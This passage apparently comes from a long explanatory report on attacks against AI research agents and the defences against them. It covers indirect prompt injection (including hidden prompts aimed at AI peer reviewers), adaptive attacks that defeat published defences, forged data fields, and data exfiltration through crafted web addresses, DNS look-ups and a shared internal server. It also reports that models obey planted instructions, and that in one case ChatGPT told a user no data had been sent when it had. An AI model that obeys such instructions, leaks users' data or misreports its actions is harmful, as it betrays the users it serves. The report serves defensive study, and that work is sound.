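A detector of hidden instructions flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages because they contain no such instructions. Invented criteria differ from genuine ones in their origin, so Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging, which tracks who introduced an idea. Before each follow-up search, the system checks whether the query depends on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far. If so, it labels the pages the search returns, and the agent may not base its conclusion on criteria or claims that only labelled pages support.

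If an agent searches for "restart drift" and finds three pages that mention it, those pages don't show that three people independently thought restart drift was important, because the search selected pages that mention the term.

Tagging lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 15.0%, preventing 8 manipulated recommendations in 160 runs and causing no new ones. Without an attack, the agents' choices remained 100% correct. Tagging added only about 1% to the amount of text the models processed. But it was triggered in only 21.2% of the attacked runs. Agents often found two of the attacker's sites in the first round, so the criterion no longer seemed to come from a single source.

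The researchers next tested an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker replaced the technical explainer with a second buying guide on another site, so that two guides mentioned the criterion from the start. This attack succeeded in 18.8% of runs without a defence and 17.5% with tagging, a difference of two runs. The prompt to check sources cut the rate to 6.9%, though it still makes agents reluctant to choose.

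A web domain costs a few dollars, so counting sites is a weak test of whether sources are independent. Luo and colleagues suggest also looking at links between publishers, the history of each page, and when an idea first appeared. If every page about restart drift dates from the same month and none of the older robot reviews mentions it, the analyst has reason to check whether someone invented it. An attacker could publish the pages a year in advance, but would then have to pick the target long before the analyst asked her question.

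## Can a model be trained to ignore instructions hidden in its sources?

Unlike agenda seeding, indirect prompt injection gives the agent instructions: an attacker hides a sentence on a web page that tells AI systems what to write. Developers have a clearer goal here than with false claims, because instructions on a robot maker's website should not determine what goes into the analyst's report. A model that followed instructions only from its developer and its user would be immune. Current models come much closer to this than those of 2023, but they still follow some of the instructions in their sources.

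### Why a model takes orders from a web page

The system joins the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the retrieved web pages into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what should follow. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, traces prompt injection to this shared channel.

Ordinary software keeps code and data separate, so a document doesn't become a program just because it contains commands. A language model has no such barrier. Developers mark where each part of its input came from, but the markers are tokens too. The model treats the parts differently only because it learned to from examples, and it may not do so for a page unlike those examples.

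Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They put instructions in text that a system would retrieve while working for someone else, rather than typing them into a chat window as earlier attackers had. They showed that this worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4.

A robot maker could hide an instruction in a line of white text on a white page. An analyst would see nothing unusual, but her agent would read the line along with the rest of the page. The instruction might be to rank the maker first, leave out its product recalls, or send her company's files to a stranger.

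### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

The best-documented cases of hidden instructions in long documents come from peer review. Some reviewers now have a language model read the manuscript and write the assessment. The authors control the text the model reads and benefit from a favourable assessment.

Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, using white text or microscopic type. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for papers that have not yet been reviewed. Most of the instructions demanded a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three manuscripts supplied an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and a few minor weaknesses that the authors could easily fix. For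 a long text, the outline is probably the better attack, because a review with some mild criticism looks more credible than pure praise.

Some people defended hiding instructions in papers as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap needs only a harmless instruction that exposes the reviewer, whereas these instructions were all written to get a better review. The count of 18 is a minimum, since authors can hide an instruction in the version they submit and remove it before publication.

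Some reviewers for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, had agreed not to use language models at all, and the organisers used hidden instructions to check whether they complied. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to use both in the review. They caught 795 reviews this way, about 1% of the total, and checked each by hand. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers who had broken the rule.

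NeurIPS, another large conference, also used hidden prompts, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer noticed a prompt when he converted a PDF to a Word file. He first rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had added the prompt, and changed his mind only when he found another in a second paper. If a human expert can't tell an organiser's hidden instruction from an author's, a model probably can't either.

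Conferences now punish authors who hide instructions in their papers. According to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), the major conferences CVPR and ICLR treat hidden instructions as collusion, and ICML may also reject an offender's other submissions. Conferences sometimes punished authors before setting clear rules. An author quoted in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) lost a paper over a hidden prompt that the conference's policies had not explicitly banned.

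Some of these manuscripts are still published. Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025, but Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November 2026 that hidden prompts had begun to appear in them. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted one such paper after its authors confirmed inserting the instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Outside publishing, Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, and hid more after being caught.

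*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records. It finds strong evidence that authors can manipulate AI reviewers and that institutions are responding, but much less evidence about how authors adapt to the new rules.

### How often AI reviewers obey

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without a hidden instruction to write only a positive review. They hid the instruction with a doctored font that displays different letters from those in the file, so a person sees something like a copyright notice while a model reads the instruction.

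The researchers looked at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. For five of the models, the table gives the share of these papers that rose to 8 or higher with the instruction.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
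| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly resisted better, though the measure makes strict reviewers look more resistant than they are. GPT-5.4 initially scored 97% of the NeurIPS papers below 8, so even a sizeable increase might not have brought a paper's score up to 8. Its score went up for 13% of these papers.

A more skilful attacker could succeed more often than the attacks in the table. When the researchers moved the instruction to the end of the paper, the share of ICLR 2023 papers that Gemini 3 Flash promoted rose to 87%. Changing the wording had an even larger effect, but repeating the instruction did not consistently help.

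The user's request may also matter. In Lin's informal test, hidden prompts had no effect when he asked the model for negative or critical comments. An analyst who asks for the three main weaknesses of every robot may therefore be harder to fool than one who asks for a general assessment, though one researcher's trial is weak evidence.

The ICML organisers got a very different result. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed their instruction more than 80% of the time. The likely reason is that a request to use two phrases looks like a harmless note on formatting, unlike a demand to praise a paper, which resembles the attacks that developers train their models to resist. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two teams used different models and methods.

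Models may have learned to refuse instructions that look malicious, rather than instructions that come from the wrong source. If so, a robot maker could still influence a report with a bland instruction hidden in a source, such as a request to include the company's name in any list of suppliers.

### Instructions on ordinary web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) measures how common such instructions are on the public web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of these instructions. After checking the matches to exclude pages that only discussed the attack, they were left with 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. Adding results from two services that scan internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

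| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Many of the people who wrote them were trying to protect their sites from automated copying. Site owners wrote about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, and only 220 came from user comments. Forum comments are a good place to plant false claims, but so far few planted instructions appear there.

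About 8 in every million pages contained an instruction. At that rate, roughly one in 4,000 reports that each drew on 30 random pages from the crawl would encounter one. But agents don't pick pages at random, and the rate was higher for some commercial subjects, such as shopping and job listings. The search also missed disguised instructions, most instructions in other languages, and any shown only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

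To test whether the instructions work, the researchers picked 100 and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the full server response. Small models followed them most often, in 8% of runs with plain text.

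About 87% of the instructions in the collection were invisible to human visitors. HTML still contains the code that hides them, which gives the model a clue. An agent that strips pages down to plain text to save space removes that code, so hidden text looks like the rest of the page. However, 20% of the runs with HTML and 26% of those with the full response ended in errors, mostly when the page was too long for the model.

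In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it. A warning in a report therefore does not prove that the rest of the report is free of manipulation.

### Teaching the model which text to obey

The simplest defence marks the outside text so that the model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, describes three ways to do this. The system can put special markers before and after the text, insert an unusual character between all its words, or convert it into a code such as base64. The system then tells the model not to obey the marked text.

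Spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it, needs no training. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Encoding the outside text separates it most clearly from instructions, but weaker models misread encoded text, and encoding makes long sources even longer. Spotlighting also depends on the model following the instruction to ignore attacks more reliably than it follows the attacker's instructions.

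StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2025, trains models to separate instructions from data. The developer reserves certain tokens to mark a slot for each, and a filter deletes any copies of these tokens from outside text. The researchers trained models on a mixture of normal examples and examples with an instruction planted in the data slot, where the correct answer ignored the planted instruction. The trained models resisted nearly all handwritten attacks, but computer-optimised attacks still often succeeded.

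SecAlign (2025), which shares some researchers with StruQ, trains the model on two answers to each poisoned example. One answer carries out the user's task, the other obeys the planted instruction, and the model learns to prefer the first. This brought attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks much stronger than those in the training data. On the Llama 3 8B model, StruQ lowered a standard score for helpful answers by 4.5%, while SecAlign left it about the same. Both teams trained mostly on short tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how well either method would protect a report built from dozens of long pages.

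OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks instructions by source, with the developer first, the user second, and web pages and other tool results last. The researchers used generated examples to train GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if conflicting ones weren't there. Resistance improved by up to 63% on their tests, including on some kinds of attack absent from the training data. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

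A ranking does not protect against an attack by the user. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which research agents produced harmful reports after users presented harmful requests as academic research.

The ranking is also hard to apply in research, because many useful pages contain instructions. A product page may include the line "see the safety manual for load limits", and a good researcher would look there. The analyst may even ask her agent to fill in a supplier questionnaire, which consists entirely of instructions from an outsider. The model has to judge whether following an instruction serves the user, and an attacker tries to influence this judgment.

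### Detecting the instructions first

Some systems check for hidden instructions separately. DataSentinel, which Liu, Jia and colleagues published in 2025, tells a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows, then gives it the suspicious page. If the secret word is missing from the answer, the detector has probably followed an instruction on the page.

A detector of this kind works well when hidden instructions can easily distract it, so the researchers trained theirs to be vulnerable. They alternated this with training an attacker to evade it. They report that DataSentinel caught both known attacks and attacks designed against it. Each piece of text the system checks requires one more model call.

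MELON (2025), by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, runs each of an agent's steps a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If both runs lead to the same action, such as sending a certain email, the action must have come from the retrieved text, and the system stops. MELON blocked nearly all the attacks in the paper's tests, but it roughly doubles the number of model calls and sometimes stops legitimate work. Because it compares actions, it would probably miss an instruction that changes only the wording of a report.

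Luo and colleagues tested detection on a research agent by having the model Qwen3.8-Flash read every new page and discard any that contained commands to an AI. It caught all the pages with such instructions and discarded no legitimate ones. Without the detector, the attacker's product came first in 5 of 160 runs and in the top two in 11. With it, both numbers fell to zero. But each of the pages it caught contained a blunt sentence addressed to AI assistants, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle subtler instructions.

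The same detector flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, yet the extra reading increased the tokens used in a clean run by 69%, from about 10,400 to 17,600.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these success rates come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, including Spotlighting, StruQ, a later version of SecAlign, DataSentinel and MELON. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

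These tests were demanding because the attackers could try many times and learn from the results. Someone who plants a page can't watch the analyst's agent respond to it, but can often rent the same model, test the page in private, and publish only a version that works.

The number of attempts matters even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

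P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Even if only 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are easy on the web. The robot maker can put different instructions on many pages, and each instruction gets another chance to work whenever a customer asks for a market report.

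Results for recent models therefore mean little without the number of attempts:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Known attacks in simulated office tasks | 1 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | One hidden instruction in a paper | 1 | 0.3–4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 10 | 33.6% |
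| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 100 | 63.0% |

The Claude figures come from tests that Anthropic published when it released the model in November 2025. The formula would predict 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, so the attempts were not independent. Some targets probably resisted nearly every attempt, while others failed after a few. The formula overstates the danger from repeated attempts on one well-protected target, but 63% is still far too high for a system that reads private files. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may resist better.

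GPT-5.2's much lower figure of 0.2% comes from a test that used a fixed set of 935 well-known attacks. The study that ran the test used this result as a baseline, because it had found a different attack that the same model could not resist.

### Forging a fact instead of giving an order

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that pass off an outsider's text as trusted information from the system. When an agent reads an email, for example, the mail program supplies the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. The model receives both in one block of text, separated by quotation marks, brackets or other punctuation.

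Suppose the analyst asks her agent what the finance director has said about the robot budget. An outsider has sent an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another, with the director named as the second sender. The mail program treats the whole text as one email, but the model may read it as two. The report may then attribute the outsider's words to the director, even though the agent did exactly what the analyst asked.

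The difference from an ordinary injection can be written down. Let I be the real instructions, T the trusted data, such as the sender's address, U the untrusted text, such as the body, and A the attacker's addition to U. An attack succeeds if the model responds almost as if A stood somewhere else:

Instruction injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

Agent data injection: LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

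Training a model to keep A out of I does nothing to keep it out of T. The forgery can work even with the wrong punctuation, because a language model infers structure instead of parsing it by strict rules as a conventional program does. Choi and colleagues found that curly quotation marks and even dollar signs could work in place of the correct punctuation.

Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned the forged information in 31–43% of cases in tests on records such as emails, calendar entries and comments. One group of tests used records of scientific papers, in which a title was planted to change the paper's review score or acceptance status. When the data was a list of the buttons and links on a web page, the attack succeeded in 33–100% of cases, depending on the model.

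The researchers then gave simulated office tasks to GPT-5.2, which had already been trained against instruction injection, and added various defences. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Added defence | Forgery succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
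| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0.0% | 36.5% |

A separate detector of hidden instructions flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 forgeries. Adding a short random code to each genuine field name works better, because an outsider can't guess the code needed to forge a "sender" field. This defence fails when the agent processes a whole list, because it may count a forged entry along with the rest. In the analyst's report, the total number of complaints about a rival's robots could then include a few invented ones.

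The attack also worked on commercial products, including Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed it was valid, but that the researchers had not heard of a fix and there were no public reports of its use in real attacks. An attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, which is easy to find out for open-source tools and harder for cloud services. The experiments measured actions and short answers, so it is still unknown how often a forged fact would end up in a long report.

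Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers could train models to distinguish trusted from untrusted data, as they now train them to distinguish instructions from data. The only defence that stopped every forgery enforces its limits outside the model, and the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

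## How does private data leave the system while it writes?

A hidden instruction can change a report or make the system send private files to whoever wrote the instruction. Security researchers call the second attack exfiltration. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make it possible: the system can read private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside world.

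The analyst's request meets all three conditions. Her agent can read the memo about buying a robot maker. It reads web pages and incoming email, which may contain instructions that models still sometimes follow. It also sends search queries and opens pages on strangers' servers. Email alone meets two of the conditions, since a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it.

Removing any one condition would prevent this kind of theft, but it would also spoil the report. The agent needs her company's files to tell which vendor suits the company, and it needs the web to describe the market.

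Willison lists 17 products and features, including ChatGPT, Slack and Claude's iOS app, in which researchers had found a way to leak private data by June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took. The models could still follow hidden instructions, so an attacker only had to find another route.

### Five demonstrated thefts

The table shows five later or better-documented cases in the order in which the vendors fixed them.

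| Case | How the instruction got in | Data within reach | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | An email | Anything Copilot had retrieved for its answer | A web address in the answer | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | An email | The connected mailbox | A web address the agent opened | August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | An email or a shared file | Connected apps, past chats, saved memories | A series of ready-made web addresses | December 2025 |
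| Name look-ups (ChatGPT) | A pasted prompt or a custom chatbot | Messages, uploaded files, the model's conclusions | Requests to the internet's directory of names | February 2026 |
| Cross-account channel (ChatGPT) | A pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom chatbot | The chat and connected apps | Notes on an internal server | By September 2026 |

All five are demonstrations by security companies, and there is no good evidence that criminals used any of them. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained user data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The OECD incident database entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that data thefts occurred before the fix, but its text is labeled as AI-generated, and the company that discovered ZombieAgent describes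 only its own tests.

The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. In several of these cases the data leaked from the vendor's own servers, so a victim's company would have found no trace of the leak in its logs.

### How a web address carries data

When a program requests a page or a picture, it sends the full web address to the server, including any text added to the end, and the server's owner can read that address in a log. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to tell the model to look up a private fact and add it to an address on the attacker's server.

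Researchers at Aim Labs found that in the EchoLeak attack, a single email could make Copilot put private data into an address in its answer. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the address as a link that leaks the data when somebody clicks it. But Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click". This is possible if the address is for a picture, because the browser fetches pictures automatically and so sends the data as soon as the answer appears on the screen.

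Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions and a filter to remove suspicious links. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the email got past both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the fix in May.

The ShadowLeak attack sent out private data without using the user's browser. *ShadowLeak*, an account by Radware, the security company that found the flaw, describes a test in which a user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The attacker emailed the user instructions in tiny or white text. Only when the user asked for a report on the day's emails did the agent read the attacker's email, along with a real one from the personnel department. It then opened a URL on the attacker's server with an employee's name and home address added to it.

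At first, the agent refused plain requests to send the data and wouldn't attach readable personal details. When an address looked suspicious, it searched for information about the address instead of opening it. The researchers finally got past this by telling it to encode the details first, which they presented as a security measure. Because the model did the encoding itself, the software that handled the outgoing request received only a meaningless string. Radware reports that this version worked every time in repeated tests but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

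The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's firewall could not inspect or block it. OpenAI had restricted which sites ChatGPT could display pictures from, but Radware found no similar restriction on the pages the agent could open.

The same method should work with other sources that Deep Research can read, such as shared drives, calendars and Teams chats, though Radware tested only Gmail. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware recommends removing invisible text from emails and monitoring whether an agent's actions match the user's request. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in the second recommendation.

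### Why fixed addresses still leak

A system can protect web addresses by approving certain sites or by restricting how the model builds an address. OpenAI tried both.

Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a weakness in url_safe, ChatGPT's list of approved sites. The list included windows.net, a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read the log of visits to it. An attacker could therefore receive stolen data on an approved site by renting storage there.

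After ShadowLeak, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add a name to the end of one. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied 37 complete addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT then spelled out the private text by opening the address for each character in turn.

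None of these addresses contains any private data, but the choice between them does. With N addresses, each request can convey up to log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question:

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits per request

After n requests, the attacker can distinguish 37ⁿ possible messages. Five requests can spell the name "Birch", one of about 69 million possible five-character strings. Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also used separate addresses for each position in the text.

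Stealing a whole document one character per request is slow, since a 2,000-character memo would take 2,000 requests. But the most valuable part of the analyst's memo is the name of the company her employer wants to buy. If an attacker already suspects that it is one of 37 robot makers, he can assign a web address to each and learn which one it is from a single request. An agent that makes 80 searches for a report could easily open one more page without anyone noticing.

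A stricter rule could let the agent open only pages that a public search engine already lists. This would block addresses that an attacker had just made up, but the attacker could publish 37 ordinary pages and wait for the search engine to list them. Limiting the number of requests would reduce the leak but not end it, because whether the agent opens even one address can reveal something about the private data. To close this route, the system has to stop private data from influencing which of an outsider's addresses it opens. Information-flow control enforces this kind of rule.

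Radware also made the theft continue after the first conversation. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and read them in later chats. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using this memory after a connected app in the same chat, but it could still use memory first and then an app. An attacker could therefore share a file that made ChatGPT save an instruction to memory. ChatGPT would then read the attacker's email and follow the instructions in it before answering each new message.

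In another version, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker, whose server automatically sent the same malicious email to each address. An attack that began with one email to the analyst could then reach the rest of her department. Radware reported these flaws in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware doesn't describe the fix.

### Ways out that nobody planned

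ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment without direct internet access. Someone checking Willison's conditions might conclude that the container is safe because it can't communicate externally.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that ChatGPT's container could leak data through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of servers. A DNS look-up passes from server to server until it reaches one that the name's owner controls. The researchers put pieces of private text in front of a name they owned and read them when the look-ups arrived.

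Check Point Research demonstrated the attack with a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can publish, which posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and asked for an interpretation. The attacker's server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it hadn't. According to Check Point, the model didn't object or ask for permission because it treated the container as unable to send data out. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

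The demonstration also shows why a channel that carries little data can do a lot of damage. The attacker took the model's conclusion and didn't need the full laboratory results. A research agent reduces a company's files to a few important findings, which are short enough to send through almost any channel.

In *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published on 8 September 2026, Check Point Research described a channel that ran through an internal server instead of the public internet. ChatGPT's containers fetched software from this server and could also attach short notes to the files stored there. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't contact each other directly, but they could all reach the server, so one account could write a note and another could read it.

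The attack then ran in four steps:

1. The attacker planted an instruction in the victim's session to check the server for notes.
2. The attacker left a command there as a note.
3. The victim asked ChatGPT an ordinary question. ChatGPT answered it, but also read the command and carried it out.
4. ChatGPT wrote the result in another note, which the attacker read from his own account.

The demonstration exposed email from the victim's connected Gmail account. In every session, the chat itself was within reach, and each connected app added more data, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

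The attack was harder to deliver than an email because the victim first had to paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation or use a malicious GPT. ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* points out that the attacker couldn't choose an account and read its mail. OpenAI has since shut down the internal server.

### Would the user notice?

Some systems ask the user before they send anything. ChatGPT has an "Always ask" setting that requires approval before a connected app performs an action. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) recommends using stricter settings of this kind and disconnecting services the user doesn't need. The analyst, for example, could connect the sales folder but not the folder with the purchase memo.

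Approval works best for rare actions with an obvious meaning, such as sending an email. A research agent opens dozens of pages, and the analyst cannot tell which addresses are part of a code. She would probably start approving them without looking.

Attackers can also falsify the approval request. The Hacker News describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which exploits users' trust in confirmation prompts to get them to approve malicious code. It affected Claude Code and a version of Copilot for programmers. The article also describes Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Copilot's safeguard against data leaks checked only the initial request, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice, and the safeguard didn't stop the second attempt. Microsoft has fixed this flaw.

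A visible record of the agent's actions might help, but the one left by the cross-account attack was easy to miss. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that in Check Point's test, a small label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. An analyst who had asked her agent to use her email would expect that label anyway.

### Secrets in ordinary searches

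An agent can also leak private data even when nobody has planted an instruction. Suppose the analyst's agent reads the purchase memo and then searches for a small robot maker's revenue, its shareholders, and the merger rules for companies of that size. None of these searches mentions a purchase, but anyone who sees all three can guess that one is planned. Researchers call this the mosaic effect.

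*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) is a test that measures this kind of leakage. It has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which the answer to one becomes part of the next. Of these chains, 790 mix a company's private documents with public web pages. The private documents come from *DRBench*, the benchmark with invented companies. In the original *DRBench* tasks, an agent could usually research the private and public parts separately, so *MosaicLeaks* uses new questions that make web searches depend on private facts.

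In one example, the files of an invented grocer, Lee's Market, show that its traffic grew 15% in 2020. The agent searches the web twice for this growth figure. Once it has the answer, it must then find the year in which Instagram's share of some content was also 15%, so it includes that number in a third search. An observer who sees the three searches in order can infer that the grocer's traffic grew 15%.

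The observer in the test is a language model that receives only the agent's web searches, as a search provider might. It doesn't see the private files, the agent's reasoning or its answers. The researchers measured three kinds of leak:

| Kind of leak | What the observer has to do |
|---|---|
| Intent | Guess what the agent is researching |
| Answer | Answer specific questions about the private files |
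| Full information | State true facts about the private files without seeing any questions |

The study's main measure counts a task as leaking if the observer gets at least one private fact fully or partly right, either by answering a question or by stating the fact unprompted. The questions help the observer by indicating which facts to look for.

All six open models in the study leaked frequently. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, the observer recovered a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Adding a warning about leaks to the prompt lowered the rate to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched the web less. The warning greatly reduced leaks from one of the other models but had little effect on another.

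### Training an agent to search discreetly

Training an agent only to find correct answers made the leaks worse, because the agent searched more and the observer could learn more from its searches. Gurung and colleagues therefore added a penalty for leaks to the training.

Running a large model as the observer throughout training would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to estimate P, the probability that a set of searches reveals a private fact. The agent sends its searches in batches. The system calculates two costs for each new batch w, where W is the set of recent searches including w:

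Direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

Mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose a new batch of searches has a 20% chance of revealing something alone, the earlier searches have a 40% chance, and all of them together have an 80% chance. The direct cost is zero, but the mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent loses points for a batch that would have carried no penalty on its own. Because the system applies the penalty to the batch that caused it, the agent can learn which searches to avoid.

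The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers every question in the chain correctly.

| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for correct answers | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for correct answers, with the penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained with the penalty, plus a privacy warning | 57.4% | 5.1% |
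| Trained with the penalty, plus a filter that removes all names | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The penalty cut leaks by a factor of eight compared with training for correct answers alone, and lowered the share of solved tasks by only 1.2 percentage points. The agent made more web searches per task than the original model (5.1 versus 3.8) but worded them more carefully. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

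The remaining leak rate depends on which model acts as the observer, and a capable one can evidently infer more than the main figures suggest. The model that labelled the training examples also judged the main results, so the agent might have learned to evade that specific model. On 100 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge found leaks in 14.3%, compared with 7.3% for the original judge. It also found more leaks in the other versions, but the penalty still made a large difference.

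A real search provider may also have information that the test withheld. Leaving the company's name out of the query helps if the observer doesn't know who is searching, but a provider knows which account sent the query. If the forklift company pays for the search service under its own name, the provider can identify it from the account alone.

The researchers designed the tasks to provoke leaks and let the observer see every search, so the leak rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The tasks also ask for answers of a few words, the private files belong to only three invented companies, and the researchers tested the penalty on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that the training works for a ten-page report.

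Some searches reveal private information however carefully they are worded. The analyst's agent can look up general robot prices without naming her company, but it can't find the latest accounts of one robot maker without naming that maker. The filter that removes all names would protect the secret but make the search useless. She could instead have the agent use a copy of the accounts already on the company's drive, or leave that part of the research to a person.

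### What the network can see

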